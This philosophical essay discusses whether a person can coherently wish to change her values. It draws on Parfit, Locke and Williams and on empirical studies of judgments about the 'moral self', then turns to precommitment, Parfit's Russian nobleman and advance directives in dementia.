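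The dilemma is most serious for uploading and similar methods. Bostrom also imagines a molecular therapy that stops his body from ageing while he sleeps. He might worry that a failed treatment would keep him from waking up, but he would not worry that a successful one would. People can agree with him about that without thinking of persons as patterns.

### Wanting it for other people, or for a cause

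The old argument concerns what I want for my own sake. But a wish can be mine without being for my benefit. Aristotle, in the same chapter, mentions mothers who wish, for their children's sake, that the children live. Aquinas writes that the will seeks what is good either for oneself or for another. He even allows that the devil could have wished, without sin, for God the Son to be equal to the Father.

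A violent man might wish to turn into somebody else entirely so that his children could sleep at night. If the gentle man who replaced him were a different person, the violent man would lose his life, but his children would still get what he wanted for them. He might be wrong that they would be better off. But he is not seeking a benefit that he would not be there to receive, so the old argument does not apply to him.

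Pruss comes across this limit while defending his story about the duplicate. A king with copies of my memories would share my values and pursue my goals with all the power of an empire, which might make the offer attractive to me even if I would not survive. To exclude this motive, Pruss separates goals for which my own existence is essential from those for which it is at most incidental. He then imagines a selfish man who either has no goals of the incidental sort or has some but believes, as Tolstoy did, that emperors make no difference to things like world peace.

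Unlike Tolstoy, the reformer thinks that the person in office makes all the difference, but she considers her own existence incidental to closing the prison. She can want a ruthless stranger in her place without expecting to gain anything from it. If she wanted to become ruthless herself and survive the change, she might have to give up some of her own virtue for the prisoners. Whether that could be right is a moral question, and the old argument is irrelevant to it.

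Many people's goals are mixed, however. Aristotle observes that craftsmen love their own handiwork and that poets dote on their poems as if they were their children. He explains that we love existence, that we exist by being active, and that the work is in a sense its maker in action. If the reformer feels this way about her draft order, she wants her own order to close the prison, and a stranger who closed it with a different plan would give her only part of what she wants. She need not be alive when her order succeeds, as long as she drafted it. But if she also wants to stand at the gate and watch the last prisoner leave, becoming someone else would defeat that part of her wish.

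## How much change in values and character can one person survive?

The reformer can want to become ruthless for her own sake only if she would still exist afterwards. So it matters whether a large enough change of character would replace her with a different person. A more extreme change than hers makes the theories easier to compare.

Suppose a gentle man takes a job as a warder in the prison she wants to close. He learns the prisoners' names and sits up with the ones who are frightened. Over ten years he hardens. At first he ignores requests, later he enjoys refusing them, and by the end he holds back letters from home because he likes to see men beg. In a second version, he is still gentle when he goes to bed one night in his first year. He has a small stroke in his sleep and wakes with exactly the character that ten years gave him in the first version. His memory is as good as it was,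 he still plays chess, and he still means to pay the rent on Friday.

### Does the gentle warder still exist?

Philosophers have offered several criteria for when a person at one time is numerically identical with someone at a later time. These are the main ones:

- The bodily view: they are the same person if and only if they have the same living body. Some versions require only enough of the same brain to support a person's mental life.
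- Animalism: each of us is a human organism, so the earlier person is whatever later thing is the same organism, kept going by one unbroken course of breathing, metabolism and so on.
- Locke's memory view: they are the same person if and only if the later one can remember, from the inside, what the earlier one did and experienced.
- The psychological continuity view: they are the same person if and only if the later one is psychologically continuous with the earlier one, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier person in the same way.

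On the bodily view and on animalism, the warder survives both changes. The stroke kills some brain tissue, but he goes on breathing and digesting, and most of his brain still works. On either view, his survival doesn't depend on his values or on how quickly he loses them.

Williams gave a well-known argument for views of this kind in "The Self and the Future" (1970). Someone tells me that he will torture me tomorrow, after wiping out my memories and giving me another person's character. This doesn't comfort me, because losing my memories and character sounds like one more bad thing that will happen to me before the pain starts. If my fear makes sense, I expect to be there tomorrow with nothing of my present mind. But Williams also described much the same events as two people exchanging bodies, and then it seems natural to say that each person goes where his memories and character go. Our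 reactions depend on how the events are described, so they are weak support for either side.

In a chapter added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke argued that being the same person depends on consciousness of the past. If a prince's consciousness of his past life entered a cobbler's body, Locke thought, the resulting person would be the prince, and answerable for what the prince had done. On Tuesday the warder remembers sitting with a frightened prisoner on Monday, so on this view he survives the stroke. The slow change threatens his survival more, because after ten years he has probably forgotten whole weeks of his first year. If we apply the criterion strictly, he is not the person who lived through them. The same would be true if he had stayed kind, because the result depends on what he has forgotten.

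Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, showed that Locke's memory criterion leads to a contradiction. A general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is impossible, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

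The psychological continuity view avoids the contradiction by allowing indirect links. Derek Parfit set out a precise version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An experience is directly connected to a later memory of it, and an intention to the act that carries it out. A lasting belief, desire or character trait is also a direct connection. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct connections and comes in degrees. Parfit counts it as strong if someone has at least half as many of these connections from one day to the next as almost all real people always have. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Reid's general is continuous with the boy through the officer, even if he has forgotten the boy's experiences.

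On this view, the warder clearly survives the slow change. If his gentle character consisted of 500 separate dispositions and he lost one a week, he would lose them all within ten years, but never more than one from one day to the next. Every link in the chain is strong, so the chain holds, although its two ends share almost no character traits.

The stroke is harder to judge. The warder needs to keep at least half as many connections from one day to the next as an ordinary person has. By a simple count he easily does, because he keeps his memories, his command of the language, his chess and his plan to pay the rent. But Parfit accepted that some connections should count for more than others, especially those that differ from person to person. The warder's unusual way with frightened men would then count for more than his knowledge of grammar, which millions of people share. If we give character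 enough weight, the total drops below half, the chain breaks on Monday night, and the man who wakes up is a different person.

In that case the gentle warder could survive becoming cruel over ten years, but not overnight. A defender can reply that history often matters to identity, since a perfect copy of a painting is not the painting. But it is hard to believe that a man's survival depends only on how fast he changes, and harder to explain why a month should be slow enough if a night is not. Parfit did not think his figure of one half marked a deep boundary. He wanted to define identity, which has no degrees, in terms of psychological connectedness, which does, and so he had to set a threshold somewhere.

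### Parfit on what matters

Parfit concluded, more radically, that numerical identity is not what matters in survival. His main argument uses an imaginary operation in which surgeons put each half of my brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with my memories and character. I can't be both, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be me. It seems to follow that I am neither. Yet if only one transplant had worked, I would have survived. My relation to each patient is just as good when both work, and that outcome can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit argued that this relation must therefore contain what matters in survival, even without identity. He took what matters to be psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause.

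Connectedness has degrees, so on this view the question is how much of the warder remains, and of what kind, rather than a yes-or-no one. After the stroke he has lost his kindness but kept nearly all his memories and plans. After ten years of slow change he has lost his kindness, most of his original plans and many of his memories. Parfit thought connectedness was at least as important as continuity, and in some ways more important. On his view, the gentle warder may therefore lose more of what matters through the slow change than he would through the stroke, even though the slow change never interrupts continuity.

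Some philosophers accept the story of the divided brain but reject the conclusion Parfit draws from it. Mark Johnston has argued that identity may be what we should care about in ordinary life, and that a strange case in which identity is lost but everything else we care about remains is an exception. The warder's case involves no division, so Johnston's reply leaves open whether his identity matters. But Parfit's view has an advantage that doesn't depend on the operation. A young warder who foresaw what he would become might be horrified, and wouldn't be much relieved to learn that the cruel man would certainly be himself.

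### "He's not the man I married"

After ten years, the warder's wife might well say that he is a different person. Olson observed that people who say this usually mean a different sort of person. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues suggest in *One—But Not the Same* that ordinary speakers' use of names and pronouns shows what they think about numerical identity.

When the warder's wife says "He was gentle when I married him, and now he's cruel", she is talking about the same man throughout. Her complaint depends on this, because she blames her husband for what he has become. If she believed that her husband had died and a stranger had moved in, she would grieve for her husband and want to know who the stranger was.

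English uses "same" for both numerical identity and likeness, but some languages have separate expressions for them. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes a test in which Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika used the Lithuanian phrases *tas pats* and *toks pats*, which, when contrasted, mean "the same individual" and "the same in kind". Once the researchers had separated the two meanings, participants were significantly more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. English speakers who say that a man is no longer the same after losing his memory may therefore mean that he is no longer like his former self.

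The best-known real case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. His friends said that he was "no longer Gage". Textbooks describe a mild and responsible man who became impulsive and foul-tempered, much like the warder after his stroke, though Gage's injury was worse. But The Psychologist reports that historians, above all Malcolm Macmillan, have reassessed the evidence, and that some people now think Gage made an impressive recovery. His friends' remark has still prompted a series of experiments on what other people would say in such a case.

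### Moral traits and judged identity

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Each participant read one of five endings, in which Jim's mind is either unchanged or loses one part. They then rated the statement that the patient is still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he had lost all his desires. Only when he had lost his moral conscience did the average fall on the disagreement side of the midpoint, at 4.8.

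Most people would never wish for a change as big as losing their conscience, so the study of single traits is more useful here. In it, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait and left everything else alone, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and powers of perception about 40% or a little less. Losing empathy for the suffering of others was rated 64%, losing shyness 57% and losing cowardice 54%, so people regard even the cure for the reformer's timidity as a large change.

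The content of a memory mattered too. Participants thought that a person who could no longer recognise loved ones would change by 69%, against 19% for someone who could no longer recognise celebrities. They put the change at 53% for losing cherished memories of time with one's parents and 22% for losing memories of the journey to work. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memory matters to people's judgments of identity mainly because it sustains relationships. For Locke, by contrast, remembering a dull train journey makes me the person who took it just as surely as remembering my wedding makes me the person who got married.

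Two of the studies used supernatural stories. In one, 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body. They expected his moral traits to go with it more than his memories or desires, and much more than his eyesight or fingerprints. In the other, 118 people chose between pairs of traits to say which would survive reincarnation. They chose every moral trait more often than any other trait, with honesty highest at 89% and messiness lowest at 6%. Believers and unbelievers answered alike. It is hard to know how far these answers apply to ordinary survival, because the participants had just been told that the soul, or the "true self", had survived.

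The study closest to the warder's ten years asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25. They rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his "true self". Moral changes averaged 62%, while faded childhood memories scored 49%. Even after so long, becoming cruel scored 71%, higher than any other change except racism. However, the question assumed that he was still the same friend.

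Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then turned to real illness in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*. Through online support groups they recruited 248 people, most of them wives or husbands of a patient. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and restraint, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had ALS, which mainly destroys control of the muscles and served as a comparison. The relatives had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier on average, so most of them had watched a slow change. Some of their average answers were these:

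| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54 | 75 | 81 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so severity doesn't explain the differences. In a statistical model of all the patients, change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of how much a patient's identity seemed to have changed, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), and loss of memory had no detectable effect. Among Alzheimer's patients alone, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28 that fell short of statistical significance, but 114 cases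 are too few to conclude that memory doesn't matter. Relatives also reported both the symptoms and the change of identity in the same survey, so a wife who already felt that her husband was a stranger might have judged his honesty more harshly for that reason.

The basic finding seems robust. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they replicated the 2014 paper's result and extended the study to compare morality with ideology and religion. *Investigating the Moral Self* adds that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give moral change less weight, and sometimes no special weight. If people's judgments about who has survived depend partly on how much they care about morality, those judgments probably have a lot to do with value.

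### Change for the worse

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, found evidence that people's judgments of identity depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. Half of his 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who enjoys hurting people after the accident, and half read about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. They then read the opinions of two characters, Art, who thinks that one man has changed, and Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he improved.

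In a second experiment with another 140 people, Tobia used Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who fears that he will lose his socialist ideals. The average was 3.63 when the man lost those ideals and 2.85 when he started with the opposite ideals and lost them.

Tobia's result makes it harder to use Gage's story to support a psychological theory of identity. A change from kind to cruel breaks as many connections as a change from cruel to kind, so on Parfit's count the two should threaten survival equally. None of the criteria for the warder's survival depends on whether he gets better or worse. Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change matters to identity. If it does, the standard theories are incomplete; if it doesn't, intuitions that depend on it are poor evidence about identity.

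The second option has strange consequences. In the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, which Tobia discusses, an operation makes Charlie, a mentally disabled man, highly intelligent, but he later loses that intelligence. Readers tend to see his rise as becoming more fully himself and his decline as a kind of death. If both reactions were literally true, the man at the end would not be the man at the beginning, although the two are extremely alike. The reactions more plausibly express what readers hope for Charlie.

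All four of Tobia's averages fall below 4, on Art's side of the scale. His participants leaned towards the view that Phineas had survived, even as a man who enjoyed hurting people. The direction of the change affected only how firmly they leaned that way.

### Starmans and Bloom's objection

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many of these experiments fail to separate personal identity from similarity. A participant who denies that the patient is "still Jim" may mean only that he is very unlike the old Jim. The wording of several questions invites this reading. A scale that runs up to "completely different now" measures difference, and a wife can deny that her husband is "the same person underneath" without thinking that he has died.

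De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that the direction of a change affects judgments of identity. A kind man who turns cruel and a cruel man who turns kind have changed by the same amount, so participants who were only reporting dissimilarity should answer both cases alike, but they answer them differently. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to a belief that everyone has a morally good essence, or true self. On this view, people think that Bob's essence emerges when he improves, and that when he turns wicked he loses that essence and is no longer Bob. In their data, belief in a good essence accounted for judgments of identity, while judgments of similarity did not. They also think Gage's family literally felt that the man they loved was no longer there, even though his body, birthday and legal identity remained.

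In their answer, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept the effect of direction and even the explanation, but not the conclusion. Bob's kindness may be the most important thing about him without being necessary for his existence, just as a church may be famous for its spire and still stand after the spire falls. They compare "no longer Gage" with "I'm not myself today", which nobody could mean literally. They also point out that we would give a new name and new legal papers to a man whose brain had been put into Bob's body, but nobody thinks of doing so when Bob turns nasty.

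The belief in a good essence doesn't fit all the earlier results either. Participants in the pill study rated removing psychopathy as the largest change, at 74%, and removing criminality at 65%. If becoming good only brought out the person who was there all along, they should have rated these cures as small changes. They may have been thinking just of how differently a cured psychopath would behave, which is what Starmans and Bloom would predict.

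Schwenkler and colleagues tested the objection. They repeated Tobia's first experiment with 268 people in the final sample and found nearly the same averages, 3.32 when the man changed for the worse and 2.65 when he changed for the better. But when they also asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors, 92% or 93% of participants in each version answered one. They then did the same with Jim's brain transplant and a final sample of 171.

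| What happened to Jim | "Still Jim", 2014 study | "Still Jim", repeat | Counted one person, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| Lost his memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| Lost his conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

In the two middle columns, a higher number means less agreement that he is still Jim. The order of the averages is the same as in 2014, though the gap between memory and conscience was not statistically significant in the repeat. The last column doesn't follow that order. People were least willing to call the man without a conscience "still Jim", but almost all of them counted him and Jim as one man, and they agreed just as strongly as in the other versions that he was born in Chicago.

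The experiment can't rule out that some participants were counting bodies, and a body keeps the same birthplace whoever lives in it. But other evidence suggests that people don't normally track a person by the body. Everett and colleagues asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. When neither mind had changed, 76% said that their loved one was the patient with the loved one's brain, and only 6% chose the patient with the loved one's body.

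Everett and colleagues also used the same experiment to defend the earlier research in a different way. They reasoned that if participants were talking only about similarity, a change of character should not affect what they think they owe to the person. When both patients had lost their conscience, the share of participants who said that neither was their loved one rose from 18% to 40%, compared with 32% when both had lost their memories. Participants then heard that there was only enough medicine for one patient. Most still chose the one with their loved one's brain, but more of them refused to save either patient when both had lost their conscience than in the other versions.

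This evidence is weaker than it looks, because our duties to someone can change while he remains the same person. A daughter may owe less to her father once he starts beating her, even if she still considers him the same person. The patients in the experiment no longer reacted even to threats to torture people they had loved. Some participants may have refused the medicine because they thought such a patient was dangerous, or because they no longer felt bound to him.

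"Same person" may also have a third meaning, besides numerical identity and likeness. Knobe suggests in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that the phrase works like words that we can use either descriptively or with a value built in. For example, a man who runs a laboratory but invents his results is a scientist in the descriptive sense but not in the value-laden one. Similarly, the warder's wife may think that the cruel man is plainly her husband but has betrayed what her husband really was. This reading explains why the direction of a change matters and why people still count only one man. It also means that De Freitas and his colleagues could be right that Gage's family meant something serious, even if nobody had ceased to exist.

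### From the surveys back to the wish

The surveys help answer the reformer's possible worry that her wish is incoherent because a ruthless version of her would be "a different person". Nine in ten participants counted only one man even when he had gone from enjoying kindness to enjoying cruelty, so speakers who use the phrase probably don't mean that there are two people. If the reformer uses words as they do, she is wishing for something to happen to one woman, which involves no contradiction.

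But no survey can establish that she would survive. If nearly everyone thinks there is one man and a philosopher has a sound argument that there are two, nearly everyone is wrong. The case for her survival has to come from theories of personal identity. Animalism and the bodily view imply that she survives any change of character that leaves her alive. Locke's view implies that she is the same person as her earlier self as far back as she can remember. The continuity view implies that she survives if she changes slowly, and probably also if she changes overnight, unless her scruples have enormous weight among the psychological connections it counts.

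The experiments are more informative about what people want for themselves. Strohminger and Nichols cite research by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) on drugs that would enhance particular traits. People were reluctant to take a drug for traits they regarded as fundamental to the self, above all empathy and kindness. They probably weren't afraid of dying, since hardly anyone thinks becoming kinder kills a person. Some may have thought they were kind enough already, or that kindness from a pill would not really be theirs. In either case, their reluctance concerned what sort of person they would be, which is much closer to Williams's condition about aims than to his condition about identity.

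The reformer, by contrast, wants to become less kind, so most people would expect her to lose more of what makes her who she is than if she were only cured of shyness. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose suggest a reason to doubt that. In three studies, they varied whether a person in a story, such as Stanley, a hacker of bad character, kept his purpose after an accident and whether he kept his moral character. They found that purpose directly affected judgments of identity and that morality did not. Their work needs repeating on a larger scale before it can outweigh the evidence for morality. But if they are right, people would find more of the old reformer in a ruthless woman who was still trying to close the prison than in a gentle one who had given up.

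## Can someone who does not share my values carry out my ends?

It is not obvious why a ruthless woman would go on trying to close the prison. The old reformer wanted to close it because cruelty to prisoners horrified her. If she lost that horror along with her scruples, she would lose her reason to continue, and a ruthless stranger might never have had it. We can turn this worry into an argument that her outcome wish defeats itself:

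1. A person's ends come from her values.
2. So a person with different values has different ends.
3. A person carries out only her own ends.
4. So nobody with different values will carry out mine.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because different values can support the same end. For example, a preacher and a surgeon may both want a village to give up drinking. Step 3 is false, because a removal man can get my piano up the stairs, as I want, without caring whether anybody plays it.

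The argument looks better than it is because "carrying out my ends" can mean any of these:

- My end comes about. The prison closes, even if it is a flood that closes it.
- The later person adopts my end. She aims at closing the prison, though she may fail.
- I achieve my end. I close the prison by my own efforts, so I must still exist.

Perhaps nobody could adopt the reformer's end of closing the prison without having some value that supports it. But she can wish for the prison to close without asking anyone to adopt that end, and someone might adopt it for reasons she would find cold.

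She does have to be careful about what her end is. She says she wants to close the prison, but her reason is what happens to the men inside. An official who closed it and packed them into a worse one would have done what she said but not what she wanted. A person who shared her values would see the mistake at once. Someone with other values might need a long list of instructions from her, and she would probably leave something out.

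### The replica who finishes the book

An end can be achieved without the person who had it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines travelling to Mars by a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. One day, a new scanner makes the recording without destroying his body but damages his heart, and he will die within a few days. He talks by video link to the copy on Mars, his Replica, who promises to care for his wife and children and to finish the book he is writing. The Replica has all his drafts and intentions, and Parfit admits that it can finish the book as well as he could.

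Parfit and his Replica are numerically distinct. When one pinches himself, the other feels nothing. Parfit argues that having a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Many people find this hard to believe, but they can still agree with him about the book. The Replica can achieve Parfit's end if that end is for the book to exist as Parfit planned it, but if Parfit's end is to finish the book himself, even a perfect last chapter by the Replica would not achieve it.

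The Replica also shares Parfit's values, so the story shows only that someone other than an end's original owner can carry it out. Parfit adds a variation in which the machine made the copy forty years ago and the Replica has lived his own life since. Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, says that this Replica might have finished whatever book Parfit was writing forty years ago, but now lacks the beliefs, desires and intentions he would need for the present one. So the recent Replica is useful to Parfit because of particular plans and knowledge that the Replica still has. A stranger who acquired those plans might do nearly as well, even if he disagreed with the book.

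### Four ways of serving an end

An end sometimes survives a change of values. Suppose a man gives a tenth of his income to the poor because he believes God commands it. He loses his faith but keeps giving, because over the years he has come to care about the families he helps. An end is fragile if only the lost value supported it. If the man had given purely out of obedience, he might have kept giving for a while from habit and then stopped.

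Sometimes the later person's own motives happen to produce the result. The finance minister has no interest in prisoners, but he notices that the prison stands on valuable land and closes it to sell the site. He may well work faster than the reformer did. This is the most fragile of the four ways, because he will lose interest if the price of land falls and has no reason to ask where the prisoners go. A person can also try to arrange such motives in advance, as in Gregory Kavka's example of a man who makes himself willing to retaliate so that nobody will attack him.

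Law, a promise or an incentive may bind someone who would rather do something else. An executor who despises a dead woman's nephew still hands him her house, because the will names him and a court would enforce it. Contracts for managers and mandates for central bankers rely on the same idea. Such constraints work even on someone hostile, but only as far as somebody enforces them, and the executor need do no more than the will requires. Hawkins (2014) points out in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that wills extend only a few rights beyond death, such as the rights to dispose of one's property and to decide who will look after one's dependants.

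Finally, the later person may defer to the earlier one's wishes. An atheist daughter arranges the Catholic funeral her father asked for. She doesn't think the prayers do him any good, but she wants him to have the funeral he wanted. Deference works better than a contract when something unforeseen comes up, since she can choose hymns he forgot to mention. But it lasts only as long as she respects him, and even then she might refuse if he asked too much of her, such as never to speak to her brother again.

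### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's story, which Tobia borrowed for an experiment, a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his socialist ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to regard her husband "only as his corrupted later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and declares that he releases her from her promise.

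Usually that would settle the matter. According to Parfit, most people believe that someone of sound mind who received a promise can always release the person who made it, whatever the promise says. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

The wife could ignore her husband if his judgement were impaired. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes, for example, can't cancel the request by begging for one. But Parfit supposes that the husband is thinking clearly. If she shares the common view about promises, she can think she is still bound only if the man now speaking is, in some sense, not the man she made her promise to.

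Parfit finds such a sense in the idea of successive selves. In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, he compares a person's life to a nation's history. We can distinguish medieval from post-imperial England without supposing that one country was destroyed and another founded. In the same way, we can speak of a new self after a marked change in someone's character or convictions. The Russian has not died, and on the psychological continuity view he is one person throughout. But his wife may think that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married. Her promise would then resemble one made to a friend, now dead, to help his children, because nobody can release her from it.

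Parfit claims only that she might plausibly see it this way. He considers the objection that people could use talk of past selves to escape their obligations, for example by saying that only a past self robbed the bank this morning. He replies that others could more plausibly say "It was you", and that the wife really believes the young man has, in a sense, gone, rather than choosing a convenient description.

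The later husband does not serve the young man's end in any of the four ways. The document and his wife serve it despite him. So the story suggests how a man might achieve his ends without relying on his later self, but it doesn't show that he can rely on that self.

### Beck's objections

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts for the sake of argument Parfit's rules about promising and tries to show that they don't produce Parfit's result. One of the rules is that a person can bind only himself. Parfit thinks I can promise to help you and all your later selves, because I can promise to help other people. But he doubts whether I can promise that all my later selves will help you, because that looks like promising on somebody else's behalf.

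Beck's best objection applies this rule to the young Russian. If the middle-aged landowner counts as someone else when he tries to release his wife, he should also count as someone else when the document transfers his land. The young man would then be giving away another self's inheritance. Parfit could answer that the document gets its force from the law, which recognises one owner throughout, and that the wife is keeping only her own promise. That would explain how the peasants get the land, but it would not show that the young man was entitled to give it away. The landowner could fairly complain that his predecessor had been generous at his expense.

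Parfit's earlier essay contains another possible reply. He says that if it makes sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments, it also makes sense to think that later selves inherit commitments. The landowner might then inherit the young man's commitment to the peasants. But heirs inherit rights as well as burdens. A son who inherits a loan that his father made can forgive the debt, and the landowner might likewise inherit the right to release his wife from her promise.

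Beck also points out that the wife may have changed. Some twenty years have probably passed since the promise, and Parfit says that he remembers few of his own experiences from twenty years ago. If the Russian has become a new self in that time, his wife probably has too, and her new self did not promise anything. This objection is weaker, because Parfit limits his claim to rare cases where the person who received a promise has changed much more than the person who made it. Her continuing intention to keep her word is also one of the direct connections that Parfit counts. Still, a real couple who had grown old together might not fit his description.

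Suppose that she has changed only a little. Beck replies that her husband hasn't changed completely either, since he has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him. So if she is still partly bound by it, he should still be partly entitled to release her. This is hard for Parfit to resist, because he insists that connectedness comes in degrees. Everything else about the young man doesn't become irrelevant just because he said his ideals were essential to him. The wife has to either consent to revoking the document or refuse, and Parfit gives her no way to work out which of the two partial claims is stronger.

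Beck's last objection concerns the marriage. If the wife has become a new self, her marriage vows no longer bind her. If her husband's change is like a death, she is his widow. Either way she is no longer his wife, and only his wife can consent to revoking the document. This is unconvincing as law, since marriage is a legal status as well as a promise, and Parfit says explicitly that a change of self resembles death only in some ways. The serious point behind the joke is that if I can't bind my later selves, I can't sincerely make any long-term promise, including a promise to stay married. Parfit would say that weaker connections may only reduce the strength of a commitment, but then they may also leave the husband with much of his power to release his wife.

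So it is doubtful whether the wife can treat her husband's words as having no effect. A simpler reason for her to refuse him could be that the peasants need the land. The young man could also have asked her to make her promise to the peasants instead of to him. Then only they could have released her, however many selves her husband had.

### Ulysses at the mast

The Russian's plan is a precommitment, an arrangement someone makes now to restrict or steer his later choices. The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to let him go. He hears the song, struggles against the ropes and sails past.

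Parfit groups Ulysses with the smoker because the Sirens' song clouds Ulysses's judgement. Ulysses's values also don't change lastingly. Before he hears the song he wants to get home, and he will want to again once the island is out of sight. His crew can expect him to thank them within the hour, and they don't have to think that he has become a different person while he shouts at them.

The Russian's wife can't expect her husband to thank her, because if he has changed his mind for good, he will resent her refusal for the rest of his life. She is choosing between two settled outlooks, while Ulysses' crew are protecting one outlook from an interruption. A person who dreads a change of values may prefer to think of himself as Ulysses, because then he needn't admit that his later self might have good reasons for disagreeing with him.

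We can test this by reversing the Russian's story. A young landowner who despises the peasants is afraid of growing soft, so he makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. At fifty he has become generous and asks her to release him. By Parfit's reasoning she could believe she is still bound to the harsh young man she married, but few of us would want her to refuse. If we support the first wife and not the second, our judgement probably depends more on our concern for the peasants than on the idea of successive selves. Tobia's results for the nobleman also suggest this.

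### Directives for a later self with dementia

Some people make similar arrangements in case they develop dementia. An advance directive is a written instruction about a person's medical treatment for when she can no longer decide for herself. The hardest cases are those in which the directive refuses life-saving treatment but the patient now seems to enjoy her life. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020) describes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of Margo, a sociable woman with advancing dementia who is clearly happy and shows no wish to die. Dworkin argued that if Margo had signed such a directive earlier, her doctors should follow it.

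Dworkin's argument depends on two kinds of interest. A person has experiential interests in enjoying things, such as a warm room or a good meal, and critical interests, which come from her judgements about what makes her life good. Dworkin thought that critical interests matter more, that patients like Margo have only experiential ones left, and that satisfying a critical interest can benefit someone who no longer remembers having it. He compared the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can spoil what came before. He therefore believed that following the directive would respect Margo's autonomy and be best for her.

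According to Byers, Rebecca Dresser objected that nobody can know enough to write such a directive, because a healthy person can't foresee how dementia will change her values and her appreciation of life. This is a good reason for caution, but people also marry and have children without knowing how it will change them, and we don't usually treat their decisions as void. However, a husband or a mother can reconsider later, while Margo may be unable to. Agnieszka Jaworska challenged another of Dworkin's assumptions, arguing that people with dementia can still value things after losing much of their memory. If she is right, Margo's case may be a conflict between two sets of values, like the Russian's.

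Hawkins gives an example that avoids Dresser's objection as far as possible. Rupina knew that dementia progresses slowly and that some patients are content, but she disliked the thought of a demented phase at the end of her life. Her directive refuses treatment for any potentially fatal condition. She now has Alzheimer's disease, enjoys most of her days and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins supposes that she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

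Hawkins argues that it would be best for Rupina to have the antibiotics. Her main premise, which she calls the nonalienness principle, is that something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds to it positively then, or would if she were aware of it. The principle allows that broccoli is good for a child who hates it, because it keeps her healthy enough to turn cartwheels. But Rupina would not respond positively, then or later, to being left to die. Hawkins adds that whatever is good for a person must be good for her at some time, so Dworkin can't say that a fitting end would benefit Rupina without benefiting her at any particular time.

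Someone who agrees with Dworkin might reject this last premise, since the shape of a life doesn't seem to belong to any one moment. Hawkins replies that we can usually say when even this kind of good occurs. If a woman wants her whole life to be a series of ever greater successes, she gets what she wants just before she dies. But this reply works only if she still wants it then, and Dworkin and Hawkins disagree about whether Rupina must still want what she wanted earlier. Hawkins's position gets more support from how odd it is to tell a contented woman who fears death that dying would be good for her.

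Hawkins also considers the idea that the earlier Rupina is a separate part of her with interests of its own, much as the young Russian is a separate self. She imagines a charity that must give a sum of money to one of two people who would benefit equally, one living and one dead. Nearly everyone would favour the living person. So comparing an earlier self to a dead person, as Parfit does, may weaken that self's claim. But Hawkins deliberately leaves promises and other special obligations out of her example, and the Russian's wife has made a promise.

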